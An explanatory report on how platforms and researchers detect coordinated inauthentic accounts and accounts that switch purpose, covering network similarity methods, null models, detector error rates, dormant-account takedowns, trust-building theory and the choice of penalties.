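The simplest way to find groups in a larger network is to put all accounts connected by a chain of ties in the same cluster. Two accounts in a cluster may therefore have nothing in common except ties to a third account. Raising the cut-off for tie strength breaks such chains but misses more guilty accounts. Pacheco and colleagues kept only the strongest 0.5% or 1% of ties in three of their five case studies.

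Their handle study is the closest to the problem of switching. They found 7,879 Twitter accounts that had used a handle another account used at a different time. In March 2017, 23 accounts took the handle @GullyMN49 within five days. The handle had been in the news two years earlier for an offensive tweet about Barack Obama, and the researchers suspect that someone was trying to keep the persona alive and avoid suspension. A separate group of six accounts rotated seven handles, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and appeared to be raising money from both sides. The data came from requests to a bot-checking website and covered only accounts checked at least ten times, so they are weak evidence of how common handle-sharing was.

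The choice of trace determines what the investigator can find. Matching text fails if the operator rewords every post, but reworded posts may still carry the same hashtags in the same order. Pacheco and colleagues looked for identical sequences of at least five hashtags on one day and found 1,809 accounts around the 2018 US midterm elections. They also counted how often accounts tweeted in the same half-hour, which exposed groups promoting cryptocurrencies and many others advertising something else.

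Web links can connect accounts on different services. Before the 2024 US election, *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) used them to identify 33 highly coordinated Telegram channels. Most cross-platform ties ran between Telegram and X, so an investigator who watched only X would have missed the Telegram part of that network. The Facebook network was largely separate.

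### Signals that only the platform holds

Facebook had been doing something similar with its own records since at least 2013. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) describes its system, SynchroTrap, which looks for accounts that repeatedly do the same thing at about the same time.

SynchroTrap counts two actions as a match if they happen within a set time of each other, such as an hour, and share either an IP address (the number identifying an internet connection) or a target. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions they took between them. If two accounts each logged in ten times and eight of the logins matched, their similarity would be 8 ÷ (10 + 10 − 8), or 0.67. Accounts that are similar enough form a cluster.

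In August 2013, SynchroTrap identified more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns. Facebook's security staff checked random samples of these accounts and judged over 99% malicious. Many had probably belonged to real people. Among the reviewed accounts that had promoted rogue Facebook apps, attackers had taken over 64% by using malware or tricking the owners, and had created 29% themselves.

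Facebook achieved that precision partly by discarding clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. It chose that threshold because almost all the accounts in larger clusters turned out to be malicious. The same rule would discard the 33 Saudi-linked accounts described earlier and the four pages that Russian operators renamed before Hungary's election. Cao and colleagues don't estimate how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

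Besides IP addresses, a platform can see devices, browser cookies, the email address and phone number used at registration, the card that pays for advertising, and the people who administer each page. These signals often decide a case because they show who controls an account, while similar posts show only that people acted alike. An operator who gives fifty pages different names and subjects still needs someone to log in to them. These signals can also appear while the posts are still harmless and comparing their content would reveal nothing.

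Outsiders rarely get this kind of confirmation. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) started with about 2,000 X accounts discussing the US election and used strict thresholds to narrow them to 34 highly coordinated ones. By 25 October 2024, X had suspended only eight of the 34. The researchers had no way to check whether X was slow to act or whether its internal records indicated that the accounts had separate owners.

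Infrastructure data can also be misleading. A university may put thousands of people behind one IP address, and a marketing agency may run pages for dozens of unrelated clients. Registration details identify whoever created an account, but that person may have since sold it. @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016) outlines LinkedIn's approach to this problem, in which one program groups accounts that share a characteristic and another scores each group as a whole as benign or malicious.

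A careful operator can also spread logins over more addresses and hours. Cao and colleagues calculate a ceiling on how many accounts could use one address in a week without detection, but with one-hour windows their formula gives about 10⁴⁹ accounts, so the ceiling offers no protection in practice. Economics is a better reason to expect limits on this kind of evasion, because extra machines and addresses cost money, and customers who buy fake followers or likes usually set a deadline.

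### Applying the method to switches

To find accounts that switched together, an investigator can use the dates of their changes as the trace. Each account's vector would record when it changed its name, returned from a long silence or lost many old posts. The German-language accounts that all stopped tweeting on 12 August 2016 would stand out in a network built from these vectors, although their later posts supported a different party.

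On a large platform, a shared date is weak evidence by itself that accounts are connected. Suppose a platform has a million honest accounts and one in a thousand changes its name on a given day, so that a thousand unrelated accounts share that date. In the Twitter study by Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 5% of handle changes that were not misleading repurposing came with deleted tweets. At that rate, 50 of the thousand accounts would also have deleted posts. If one in ten of those had just returned from months of silence, five accounts would share all three changes. A group of five could easily be a coincidence, but a group of 30 would deserve a closer look.

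Multiplying the three rates would be a mistake because it treats them as independent across the whole population. People who return after a long absence often tidy up their profiles, so innocent changes also occur together. Outside events can also lead unrelated people to make similar changes at the same time, as when fans add a new album title to their names. Shuffling the records would give a fairer estimate of how often such groups appear by chance. The investigator reassigns the dates of name changes at random thousands of times, keeping the number on each day and the number for each account the same, and counts how often equally large groups appear. Silva and colleagues do this kind of shuffling with shared posts, hashtags and links. None of the studies in this section has tested this method on accounts known to have switched purpose, so its error rate is unknown.

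Combining traces should help if they are independent. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) calculate that using *M* independent traces of equal strength divides the signal needed from each by √*M*. With four traces, the signal in each could be half as strong as one used alone would need. Name changes and deletions often happen together, so they would count as fewer than two independent traces.

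### Accounts with no shared past

Accounts bought from different sellers have unrelated histories, so a similarity network correctly shows no tie between them until the buyer starts using them.

After accounts switch purpose, their old posts still obscure the connection between them. Suppose two bought accounts have each shared 200 links, none of them the same, and the new owner then uses both to share the same ten. If every link has equal weight, the accounts' similarity over their whole history is 10 ÷ 210, or about 0.05, but their similarity since the switch is 1. An investigator should therefore compare recent activity separately, in windows of a few weeks, even though a short window contains less evidence.

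Detection also takes a minimum amount of time, because detectors need enough activity to compare. Silva and colleagues require at least ten relevant posts and ten different items from each account, so their method would take at least ten days to detect an account that shared one campaign link a day. An operation that needs only a weekend could finish before then.

The platform may see a link between the accounts earlier, when the buyer logs in to all of them from one laptop or adds the same administrator to several pages. The recent records are again the useful ones. A buyer can avoid creating this link by using a separate device and internet connection for every account, at some expense. Sellers sometimes log back in to accounts they have sold, so two accounts may share a device only because the same person sold them to different customers.

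### How much similarity to expect by chance

People who post a lot will overlap with each other whether or not they coordinate. Silva and colleagues give an example from a Cuban operation, in which two pairs of accounts each had a similarity of about 0.74 in the hashtags they used. Chance would produce a similarity that high less than 1% of the time for the less active pair, but more than 90% of the time for the more active pair.

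They estimated these odds with a null model, which simulates how accounts would behave without coordination. It keeps each account's activity and each hashtag's popularity roughly the same but matches accounts to hashtags at random. The typical chance similarity was about 0.2 between two accounts with ten hashtag uses each, and above 0.9 between two with 500 uses each. A fixed cut-off will therefore flag many of the busiest ordinary users, who are likely to include activists and journalists on political subjects.

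The simulation also has to reflect how people behave. Iannucci and colleagues tested four null models on 26 known operations. One accounted for the hours when each person was normally active, and another for crowds reacting to the same viral post. For most types of activity, the choice of null model changed how detectable the operation appeared. They also found that their search methods could nearly always extract a tightly connected group that passed a statistical test, even when that group was not the real operation. A dense cluster on a network diagram is therefore weak evidence of a campaign.

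Small groups are much harder to detect than large ones. In the model that Iannucci and colleagues use, a search through every possible group of *k* accounts among *n* can succeed when the average tie inside the group exceeds chance by about

2√(ln(*n* ÷ *k*) ÷ (*k* − 1))

standard deviations. Among 10,000 accounts, a group of 200 needs an excess of 0.28 and a group of 20 needs 1.14. The formula is only approximate for populations of this size, and no computer could actually check every group, so practical methods need a stronger signal still.

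Comparing accounts with ordinary users can overturn a finding. Earlier studies suggested that different governments' operations coordinated with each other, but according to Iannucci and colleagues, the evidence disappeared when *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) added ordinary accounts as a control group.

The harmless posts that operators use to build trust can be weak evidence that accounts are working together. In *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation*, Saeed, Ali and colleagues (2024) found identical motivational quotes in Twitter operations linked to Iran, China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and suggest that the operators drew on a common source. But a popular quote can spread without any contact between the people posting it. An investigator who links accounts by such posts may group unrelated operations together and include ordinary users who shared the same quote.

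### Fans, activists and newsrooms

A null model can rule out chance, but people also coordinate legitimately. Fans agree to push a hashtag at eight o'clock, and campaigners paste the same message to their representatives. Newspapers in one group may post the same story within minutes, from accounts with the same administrator and payment card.

Such groups regularly appear in the results. In the hashtag study by Pacheco and colleagues, the largest cluster had 404 accounts on one day and came from Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president after gun deaths. Pacheco and colleagues also warn that share buttons on news sites can lead strangers to post identical text.

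Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, examined what coordinated groups were doing. From about 4.5 million tweets, mostly from October to December 2023, they identified 11 groups with 541 accounts. They kept only the strongest 0.001% of ties, so these were not marginal cases. Even so, the widely shared misleading claims were concentrated in three groups. Most of the others engaged in advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals.

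The accounts in one group had posted a call for a ceasefire written by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation that ran the campaign openly on its website. But they had almost no other original tweets and reposted heavily, and the researchers suspect that a network of bots may have joined in. Proving that a campaign is genuine therefore doesn't prove that every account taking part is genuine.

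To tell the groups apart, Elmas, Silva and colleagues read their material and checked claims in the 191 posts that at least five members of a group had reposted. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 marked 12 posts as misleading, and a researcher confirmed them against fact-checks. The team doesn't report checking the other 179 by hand, so the model may have missed some misleading posts. Neither abusive language nor emotional tone was correlated with misleading claims, so both were poor substitutes for this work.

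Checking claims still doesn't establish who runs the accounts, because an operator can spread true stories through invented people and a sincere activist can repeat a falsehood. For a suspected switch, it is more useful to ask whether the accounts hide a common owner and whether they used to be something else. A fan club has usually been one for years and says so in its profile, while a group of recipe pages that all become local news outlets in the same week is harder to explain innocently.

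Bot detection can also miss coordinated accounts. In two of the three case studies where Pacheco and colleagues could check, a bot detector classified most of the coordinated accounts as human.

There is no good figure for how often these methods wrongly flag genuine activists. SynchroTrap's error rate of less than 1% applies to large groups that Facebook staff reviewed, most of which were selling likes, followers or diet pills. Other studies compare operations with random users or with ordinary accounts discussing the same subjects, and don't give a separate false-positive rate for organised campaigners.

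*TeleTwin* (2026), which proposes a simulation of Telegram for testing detectors, includes a more suitable measure. It sets each detector to catch 80% of the campaign's channels, then counts the ordinary channels that the detector wrongly flags on each political side. A large difference between the sides would suggest that the detector has learned to recognise opinions. Anyone buying or approving a detector could ask for the same test on unions, churches and fan clubs.

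### Campaigns the detector has not seen

Investigators rarely have labelled examples from the operation they are looking for. They can train a detector on old operations and hope the new one is similar, or use a method that needs no examples.

Saeed and colleagues tried the first approach on 19 state-linked Twitter campaigns. Their classifier scores each account separately, using 45 features such as posting hours, writing style, and how often the account reposts or mentions others. One feature is the use of apps with counterfeit names, such as "Twitter for Android" with an extra space. When trained only on accounts from the Russian Internet Research Agency, the classifier identified 24,247 of 25,667 accounts from the other campaigns, or 94%, but it performed badly when trained on very small campaigns.

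This shows that operations had habits in common between 2018 and 2022, but the figure is now mainly of historical interest because Twitter has since closed its free research access and stopped showing which app sent a tweet. The test was also easier because the innocent accounts were random users rather than people arguing about the same subjects. The classifier wrongly flagged 11 of 629 such users, or 1.7%. If one account in 400 were guilty, only about 12% of the flagged accounts would be guilty at that error rate.

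Smith, Ehrett and Warren (2024), in *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild*, tried the other approach at realistic base rates. They gave their program five weak warning signs: a blank profile description, fewer than 100 tweets, text duplicated across several accounts, use of an unusual app, and more than 100 tweets a day. The program found hashtags used by unusually many accounts with these signs. It then sorted all the accounts into one large ordinary group and a few small suspicious ones.

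The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, roughly the detector's average precision as it catches a larger share of the guilty accounts. A random ranking would score about the base rate.

| Topic and origin of the operation | Base rate | Warning signs only | Signs and hashtags | With labelled examples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Xinjiang (China) | 0.30% | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Hong Kong (China) | 0.21% | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
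| US presidential debates (Iran) | 0.05% | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Black Lives Matter (Russia) | 0.17% | 0.006 | 0.13 | 0.49 |

Combining the signs with hashtags helped every time, and 0.13 is still 76 times better than guessing. But an analyst who relied on the program for the Russian operation would spend most of the time reading innocent accounts. Smith and colleagues suggest that the smaller dataset or unsuitable warning signs may explain the poor result. Trust-building could also contribute, because an account that someone has spent a year preparing has a description and plenty of tweets, and so doesn't show two of the five signs.

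The newest results vary just as much. Silva and colleagues combined reposts, hashtags and links to rank accounts in nine operations, and their best version had an average AUC of about 0.75. It was almost perfect on one Venezuelan operation but scored 0.34, worse than guessing, on an Iranian one. These scores exclude accounts with too little activity to compare, which made up about half of the operations' accounts overall and 91% of those in another Iranian operation.

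Operations differ in what their accounts have in common, so the best trace for one may be useless for the next. For example, in tests by Ariyarathne and colleagues, matching reposts did almost perfectly on an AI-driven botnet but poorly on average across 32 state campaigns. An average score can therefore hide complete failures. Before relying on a detector, an investigator should ask for its worst result on a campaign it was not trained on and how many accounts the test left out.

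## Acting before the switch

Measuring a change in an account takes time, and some operators need only a weekend after the switch to do what they planned. Platforms can act earlier by looking for accounts that are still being prepared. They can also limit the privileges they give accounts with long, clean records, which makes preparing one less worthwhile.

### Half a million accounts with impossible names

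Meta disabled at least 575,000 dormant Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan. Because the accounts had almost no behaviour for conventional classifiers to analyse, Meta looked at their names and registration records, which every account has from the start.

Meta's example of a script-generated Hindi name is one letter repeated three times, a space, and another letter repeated three times. Meta compares it to calling somebody "SSSSS KKKKK". In a genuine name such as Ujjwal Kashyap, some consonants are joined into compound characters.

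The registration records also differed from those of ordinary new users, and the script had created the accounts in bursts. Meta doesn't say which registration details it used. This is sensible, because operators would change them if they knew, but it means outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was.

The name clue will probably stop working, since an operator can avoid it by using a list of real names. Bursts of registrations are harder to avoid, because 575,000 registrations spread evenly over a year still come to about 1,575 a day.

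Meta caught the accounts before they had contacted anyone, so it could only infer their purpose. It thinks one group probably made them for another to use, but it can't rule out a single operator doing both.

The operator may also have lost little money. University of Cambridge researchers found that passing Instagram's phone check costs roughly 10 cents per account, and at that price replacing the whole stock would cost about $57,500. The new accounts would then need time to age, unless the operator bought aged ones.

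### What an innocent dormant account looks like

People leave accounts idle for ordinary reasons. They join to read one group or log in to a game, then forget the password. Some want to reserve a name. Others may wait to use an account to protect their privacy. Friedman and Resnick, who research online reputation, describe a system that issues anonymous identities. Its users should wait a random length of time before using one, so that the issuer can't match a new name to the last person who asked for one.

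To an outside observer, a real person's inactive account looks much like a fake one held for later use, with no posts and few contacts. The differences are mostly in the platform's own records. An ordinary person usually registers alone, under a plausible name, on a device that holds one or two accounts. Each of these signs has exceptions. A school class may sign up on the same afternoon from one internet address, and some people type a nonsense name to avoid giving a real one. A platform therefore needs several clues that support the same conclusion.

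Even a small error rate matters, because there may be many innocent accounts. Suppose a platform has 100 million of them and its test wrongly flags one in a thousand, or 100,000. If the test also catches all 575,000 accounts in a batch like Meta's, 85% of the flagged accounts are guilty. If the next batch has only 20,000 accounts and the test catches them all, the figure drops to 17%. Meta gives no error rate for its own test.

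These mistakes would also be hard to notice, because someone who hasn't logged in for four years won't appeal until they come back. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence of accuracy. A gentler option is to leave a doubtful account alone and ask for proof of identity when it becomes active again. One returning user can provide that in a few minutes, but an operator reactivating 10,000 accounts would have great difficulty providing it for all of them.

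### An Iranian network caught early

In its March 2026 report, Meta says the Iranian network that mixed general news with political posts was "in its infancy" when the company caught it. Meta removed 294 Instagram accounts, eight Facebook accounts and two pages in late 2025. Most of the network targeted Americans, and an older, smaller part targeted Iraq.

The operators carefully built a core of "creator" accounts, each with a job, interests and several AI-generated pictures. These personas included an American political scientist with a PhD and an Albanian cartoonist. A larger ring of simpler "amplifier" accounts liked, shared and commented on the creators' posts. The operators used clean devices and disguised their internet addresses, but investigators still found signals linking the accounts to people in Iran.

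Meta acted before the network had a proper audience, but the network had already begun pursuing its purpose. The operation had been running on X since 2024, and the creators were already posting criticism of Israel and US foreign policy when Meta stepped in. About 41,000 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts. Meta says that real communities hardly engaged with these accounts, so many of the followers may have been fake or inattentive, but it gives no breakdown.

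The operators' next attempt is a better example of catching accounts before use. After the removal, they gave up on elaborate personas and quickly made many new accounts. One group commented on protests and government crackdowns inside Iran. The other consisted of American personas that did almost nothing, which Meta thinks the operators were holding in reserve. Automated systems removed some of the new accounts, and investigators removed the rest.

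Meta found these idle personas because it was already watching for the same people to return. The Pakistani stock was exposed differently, because its accounts were recognizable as a batch. A new operator who makes thirty plausible accounts by hand would leave neither kind of clue.

### How far outsiders can check

Both descriptions of these events come from Meta. For influence operations, the company gives vetted researchers access to an archive of the networks' formerly public posts. It also publishes technical indicators that other companies can search for. Researchers can therefore examine what the Iranian personas said, but not the login evidence that tied them to Iran.

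An archive of posts is little help with accounts that never posted, but another company's records can be more useful. In a separate case, Meta passed details of a Russian network to OpenAI, which did its own investigation and removed activity from the same network. Meta reports no such confirmation for the 575,000 accounts.

The platform could provide some evidence without revealing its methods by letting outside reviewers examine a random sample of the accounts. It could also keep a few hundred of them restricted and watch who tried to log in. If people other than the creators tried, that would support the theory that one group supplies accounts to another.

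### Why an enemy tells the truth first

Platforms will miss some prepared accounts, so it matters how much they let an account do because of its past good conduct. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) describes the basic problem of deciding whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain and can be judged only by their actions.

In this kind of model, the other person may be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains by misleading. A single lie exposes the enemy and ends their influence. Each time they speak, they therefore compare two things:

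betray now if the gain from betrayal today > the value of staying trusted.

An adversary builds trust by sharing accurate, useful information while little is at stake, then exploits that trust once the stakes are high enough. A page that posts real vaccination sites or shopping deals fits this description well.

Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in later models, trust-building usually comes first, followed by exploitation that destroys the trust. The problem may be worse on social media, where most followers seem to stay with a repurposed account, so an operator can betray them and still keep much of the audience.

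Ettinger and Jehiel (2020), in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, had students in Paris play a game of this type. A sender learned which of two equally likely states was true and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a number between 0 and 1, and earned more the closer it was to the truth. Each pair played 20 rounds, and the fifth round counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer that never lied. The rest were people who earned more when the receiver was wrong.

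Of the human senders, 28% told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, compared with the roughly 14% expected if everyone had reasoned perfectly. They averaged 361 points over the first five rounds, while those who lied sooner averaged 292.

Of the receivers who had seen four true messages, 57% trusted the sender at least as much in the fifth round as before. Another 24% had grown steadily more trusting but became cautious when the stakes rose. Their expected score was 695 points, compared with 615 for the first group.

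The clean record was misleading. Of 500 pairings, 212 reached the fifth round without a lie. The sender was a computer in 100 of those and a person in 112, and nearly all of those people then lied. So after four true messages, the chance of a lie was slightly over half, while a receiver who assumed that people lie at random would have put it at 10%.

These results may not apply to social media users, since the players were students playing for a few euros and these receivers did not know what the senders were paid for. Telling another set of receivers what the senders were paid for made little difference in the first two games, though players learned something after that. A platform encounters this deception many times, so it should be better prepared than followers, who may encounter it only once.

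### Why 300 clean posts prove so little

The receivers' mistake has an accepted statistical form, the rule of three. If something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For 300 trials with no violation, the limit is about 1%, because if the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The rule assumes that every trial carries the same risk, so it works for random failures, such as a publishing tool that occasionally posts a broken link. But an operator who plans to post recipes until an election will reliably produce 300 clean posts, and the true risk in the 301st may be 100%.

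In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new accounts, 900 never break the rules, 90 belong to careless people who break them in 1% of their posts, and 10 belong to operators who are waiting to switch purpose. After 300 posts each, only four or five of the careless people still have a clean record, but all ten operators do. The careless users' share of clean accounts has fallen from 9% to about 0.5%, while the operators' share has risen from 1.0% to 1.1%. Requiring 3,000 clean posts would remove the remaining careless users but leave all ten operators.

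A clean record is still useful because careless users also cause harm, but it shows only whether the user is careless. It also covers only what the account has had a chance to do, so 300 recipes are weak evidence of how even an honest owner would handle a large advertising budget.

### Cheap names and expensive newcomers

If a platform can't blindly trust old accounts, it might be equally suspicious of everyone or especially suspicious of newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyzes the harm that suspicion does in places where people can change names freely.

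In their model, players meet at random and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the cooperative partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Permanent names sustain cooperation because players can punish a cheat at the next meeting. But if players can change names for free, a cheat can keep the extra point and return under a new name without being recognized.

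To prevent this, players must lose at least as much by starting again as they gain by cheating. Established players impose this loss by treating newcomers badly, an arrangement Friedman and Resnick call paying dues. If a tenth of the players leave each period, established players have to cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time, which lowers the average payoff from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does noticeably better when players occasionally make mistakes or a few are malicious.

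The average loss is small, but it comes largely from how established players treat honest newcomers. Dues create a further problem for account switching because they make an old account worth more than a new one, and sellers of aged accounts profit from the difference. The model leaves this out because its players can't sell their names. They also don't know when they will leave. Friedman and Resnick point out that a player who chose when to leave would have a reason to cheat just before leaving, which is very close to what an operator does.

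They consider two ways of avoiding the dues. One is an entry fee, such as the $5 that the discussion site MetaFilter has charged new members. But a fee large enough to worry a rich cheat will keep out honest people with less money, and a state-backed operation can pay it easily. Even free hurdles keep out honest people. Hill and Shaw, in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied wikis that began requiring contributors to log in. The requirement stopped a lot of bad edits, but most of the contributions it deterred were good ones.

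The other proposal is to give each person a single identity per community, which they can't replace. An intermediary checks who is applying and certifies a pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic technique called a blind signature. Friedman and Resnick compare this to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The user stays anonymous but can't come back under a second certified name.

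This would seriously hinder anyone making half a million accounts, but it would do much less to stop someone who spends two years on one account before switching its purpose, or who rents out a certified identity.

### What it costs to wait

An operator will prepare an account only if it seems likely to pay:

chance of cashing in × value of the access > cost of preparing the account.

Suppose an account costs $3 a month to maintain for 12 months, or $36, and the operator has a 40% chance of using it before the platform removes it. If the access is worth $60, the operator gets back $24 on average, a loss of $12. If it is worth $150, the average return is $60, a profit of $24. The operator breaks even when the access is worth $36 ÷ 0.4, or $90.

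A platform can move that point in several ways:

| Situation | Cost | Chance of cashing in | Access must be worth more than |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | $36 | 40% | $90 |
| Platform finds more prepared accounts | $36 | 20% | $180 |
| Waiting period doubles to 24 months | $72 | 16% | $450 |
| Dormant account with no upkeep | $0.10 | 40% | $0.25 |

The third row is based on a constant monthly risk of removal, so the chance of surviving two years is 40% of 40%, or 16%. All these calculations include the full upkeep even for accounts the platform removes early, so they somewhat overstate the cost.

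Longer waits hurt operators who have to keep an account active, but have little effect on those who leave it idle. Doubling the wait for the dormant account in the last row would raise its break-even point from 25 cents to about 63 cents. For idle accounts, finding them or giving no credit for age without normal use works better. A platform can also lower the value of the access. In the original example, a limit that cut the value from $150 to $60 would turn a profit into a loss.

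The calculation fits scammers better than governments. A state that wants to influence an election may not care whether an account pays for itself.

### Resetting trust after a change

The most direct preventive measure is to treat an account as new for some weeks after its purpose changes. The owner could keep the followers and posts, but the platform would rank and limit the account as it does any new one. That would remove much of the advantage of buying an old account.

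A bad reputation, by contrast, should stay with an account when its name changes. Friedman and Resnick describe how eBay let users change their names but kept their feedback attached, so they couldn't shed complaints by renaming, though determined users could still register new accounts. To stop users from escaping a bad reputation or exploiting a good one through a rename, a platform should keep the account's penalties and suspend its privileges.

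A changed handle alone is a poor trigger for a reset. In the study by Cuevas and colleagues, most of the YouTube channels that changed their handle had not taken on a new identity, so resetting all of them would have penalised roughly 6,800 channels for little more than a new label. Requiring several changes together would be fairer, such as a new name, handle and description along with a new administrator or login country. A change of administrator or login country would also help to reveal a sale, which the buyer and seller are unlikely to report.

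Such a test would have caught the four Russian pages renamed together before Hungary's 2026 election, and they would have lost their standing just as the campaign began. It might have missed the patriotic pages run from France and Spain because they kept their names.

### Telling the followers

Facebook already tells followers when a popular account changes its name, but it is unclear whether such notices make people leave. Members of the west London group left in protest at its sale, but that group was a local community, so their reaction is weak evidence of how followers of other accounts would respond.

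Better evidence comes from a pilot in Mexico on a different problem. Meta sent warnings to people aged 13 to 24 who were connected to accounts it had removed for links to criminal organisations, and more of them then unfriended people or deactivated their accounts. Messages sent to a user's support inbox got the most engagement, and Meta found in a later campaign that a second message could strengthen the effect considerably. Meta doesn't publish the size of any of these effects. A notice that a recipe page has changed its name may also have less effect, because it is less alarming than a warning about criminal organisations.

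X's location labels, by contrast, appear only on profile pages, and Chuai and colleagues found that they had no measurable effect on reposts or replies. The two cases suggest that a platform should send the notice to followers more than once and include the account's former name.

### Delaying reach and advertising

A delay works best against attackers who have to act quickly. The hackers who turned YouTube channels into fake Tesla channels had to finish before the owners noticed. If YouTube blocked a channel from livestreaming for 48 hours after it changed its name, many owners would have time to recover their channels. The wait would only slightly inconvenience an honest owner who is rebranding.

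A buyer who owns the account can wait out a delay, but an operator with a deadline has to make the visible changes sooner. If a page's reach were limited for 30 days after a name change, an operator trying to influence a vote would have to rename the page at least a month beforehand, which would give investigators another month to find it.

Limits on advertising would affect only some operations. A waiting period before new pages could advertise would have slowed the French and Spanish network, which built its audience with ads, but not the Iranian network, which bought none. Some scams also don't need a trusted account. Meta disabled about 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Uganda, that posed as animal rescuers and other charities. Their distressing videos spread without the operators having to gather followers or message anyone.

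For cases like that, it makes more sense to limit the risky action. Meta now looks for donation requests combined with links to outside payment services and signs of coordination. A platform could hold back such a link until it had checked the charity, however old the account. This also addresses the weakness in the rule of three, because the check happens whenever the operator chooses to act.

No platform seems to have published a trial of trust resets or delays, so we don't know how many switches they prevent. A platform could run one without much difficulty by applying a 30-day limit to a random half of the accounts that change identity, then comparing how many in each half go on to defraud people and how much reach the honest owners lose. Operators would adapt once they noticed the limit, perhaps by keeping the old name and changing only what they post, so the platform would also have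 to track switches that didn't trigger it.

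## From a flag to a decision

How far to trust a flag depends on which accounts the detector examined. Take the version of the profile classifier by Elmas and colleagues that looks for traces of an old identity. With its recall of 92.7% and false positive rate of 37.4%, 1,000 popular accounts that had drastically changed their name and description would give these results:

| Share truly repurposed | Repurposed accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Precision |
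|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 82% | 760 | 67 | 92% |
| 50% | 464 | 187 | 71% |
| 10% | 93 | 337 | 22% |

The first row matches the researchers' test sample, which leaves out the 311 accounts that the annotators couldn't decide on. If all of those were innocent and the classifier wrongly flagged them at the same rate, precision would be about 76%.

The classifier flagged 106,548 of 1.57 million popular accounts. The flagged accounts had made 180,689 suspicious changes of identity, an average of 1.7 each. Repeated changes could come from operators who reuse accounts, or from pop fans who rewrite their profiles for each new favourite. By May 2022, Twitter had suspended 22,063 of the flagged accounts (20.7%), and their owners had deleted another 7,800 (7.3%).

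The 20.7% suspension rate doesn't measure the classifier's precision, because Twitter had no explicit rule against repurposing. It could leave a repurposed account online, or suspend a wrongly flagged one for something unrelated, such as spam. The 72% still online aren't all switches that Twitter missed, since some were false alarms and others may have broken no rule. Deletions are ambiguous too, because people may delete accounts to hide a switch or because they are tired of Twitter. The study doesn't report how many unflagged popular accounts Twitter suspended over the same two years, which would be a useful comparison.

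### What a reviewer needs to see

When users report an account to Meta, reviewers look at its name, profile picture, past violations and a few recent posts, according to *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026). This was the first decision on an account ban by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation. Those details may be enough to judge an abusive account, but they don't reliably reveal that an account has switched purpose. Recent posts show only the new purpose, and the operator may have spent months building a clean record.

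To judge a suspected switch, the reviewer needs the dated records described earlier, with the old and new profiles side by side and posts from both periods. Some of the classifier's false alarms came from accounts with an empty description in one snapshot, where a person could tell from the name alone that the purpose was the same. A reviewer who sees only a score can't correct such mistakes. The score is best hidden until the reviewer has recorded a verdict, so that it doesn't sway them.

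The Board's case shows that reviewers can easily miss the larger pattern. A journalist complained to people she knew at Meta about an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. After the first review, Meta removed one abusive post. Only a second review found two posts with a bullseye over her face, and Meta banned the account. The Board upheld the ban but wanted a more detailed framework for reviewers that still left room for context. Detailed criteria make it less likely that two reviewers will reach different verdicts on the same facts, but if the criteria are too rigid, reviewers can overlook a threat that doesn't fit the template.

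### When to require a second signal

A flag raises the odds that an account has been repurposed. The multiplier is the recall divided by the false positive rate, which for this classifier is 0.927 ÷ 0.374, or about 2.5. If 10% of the accounts are repurposed, the odds start at 1 to 9, and one flag raises the probability from 10% to only 22%.

Suppose a second signal, such as a device shared with known scam accounts, appears on 60% of repurposed accounts and 2% of innocent ones. It multiplies the odds by 30, so an account with both signals is about 89% likely to be repurposed. Requiring both signals lowers recall, because only 56% of the repurposed accounts would show both.

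This calculation works only if the signals are independent of each other among both guilty and innocent accounts. When an account has a new name, a shared device therefore adds more evidence than a new description does, because rebranding can cause a new description but not a shared device.

How much certainty to require depends on what the platform intends to do. A penalty is worth imposing when

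probability of guilt > harm to an innocent owner ÷ (harm to an innocent owner + harm prevented if guilty).

If banning an innocent owner does nine times as much harm as banning a guilty one prevents, the platform should be at least 90% sure of guilt before it bans. If briefly limiting an innocent owner's reach does only as much harm as limiting a guilty one's prevents, 50% is enough. These weights are judgements, and a platform should write them down before it sees the cases. A 22% chance of guilt wouldn't justify either penalty under these weights, though it could justify a closer look.

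### Choosing a response

| What the platform knows | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| The account hid a change of identity, but its content is harmless | Tell followers about the change |
| Two independent signals, but no human review yet | Limit reach and advertising for a few days |
| Signs of a hack or sale | Freeze posting and ask for proof of ownership |
| A reviewer has confirmed a concealed switch used for fraud or an influence operation | Remove the account and preserve the records |
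| One operator controls several such accounts | Remove them together |

Meta's penalties leave a gap in the middle of this range. Meta bans an account either for one very serious violation or after enough strikes (recorded violations that expire after a year). An account that has just switched purpose may have no strikes, so Meta would have to treat the switch as very serious or wait for more violations before banning it.

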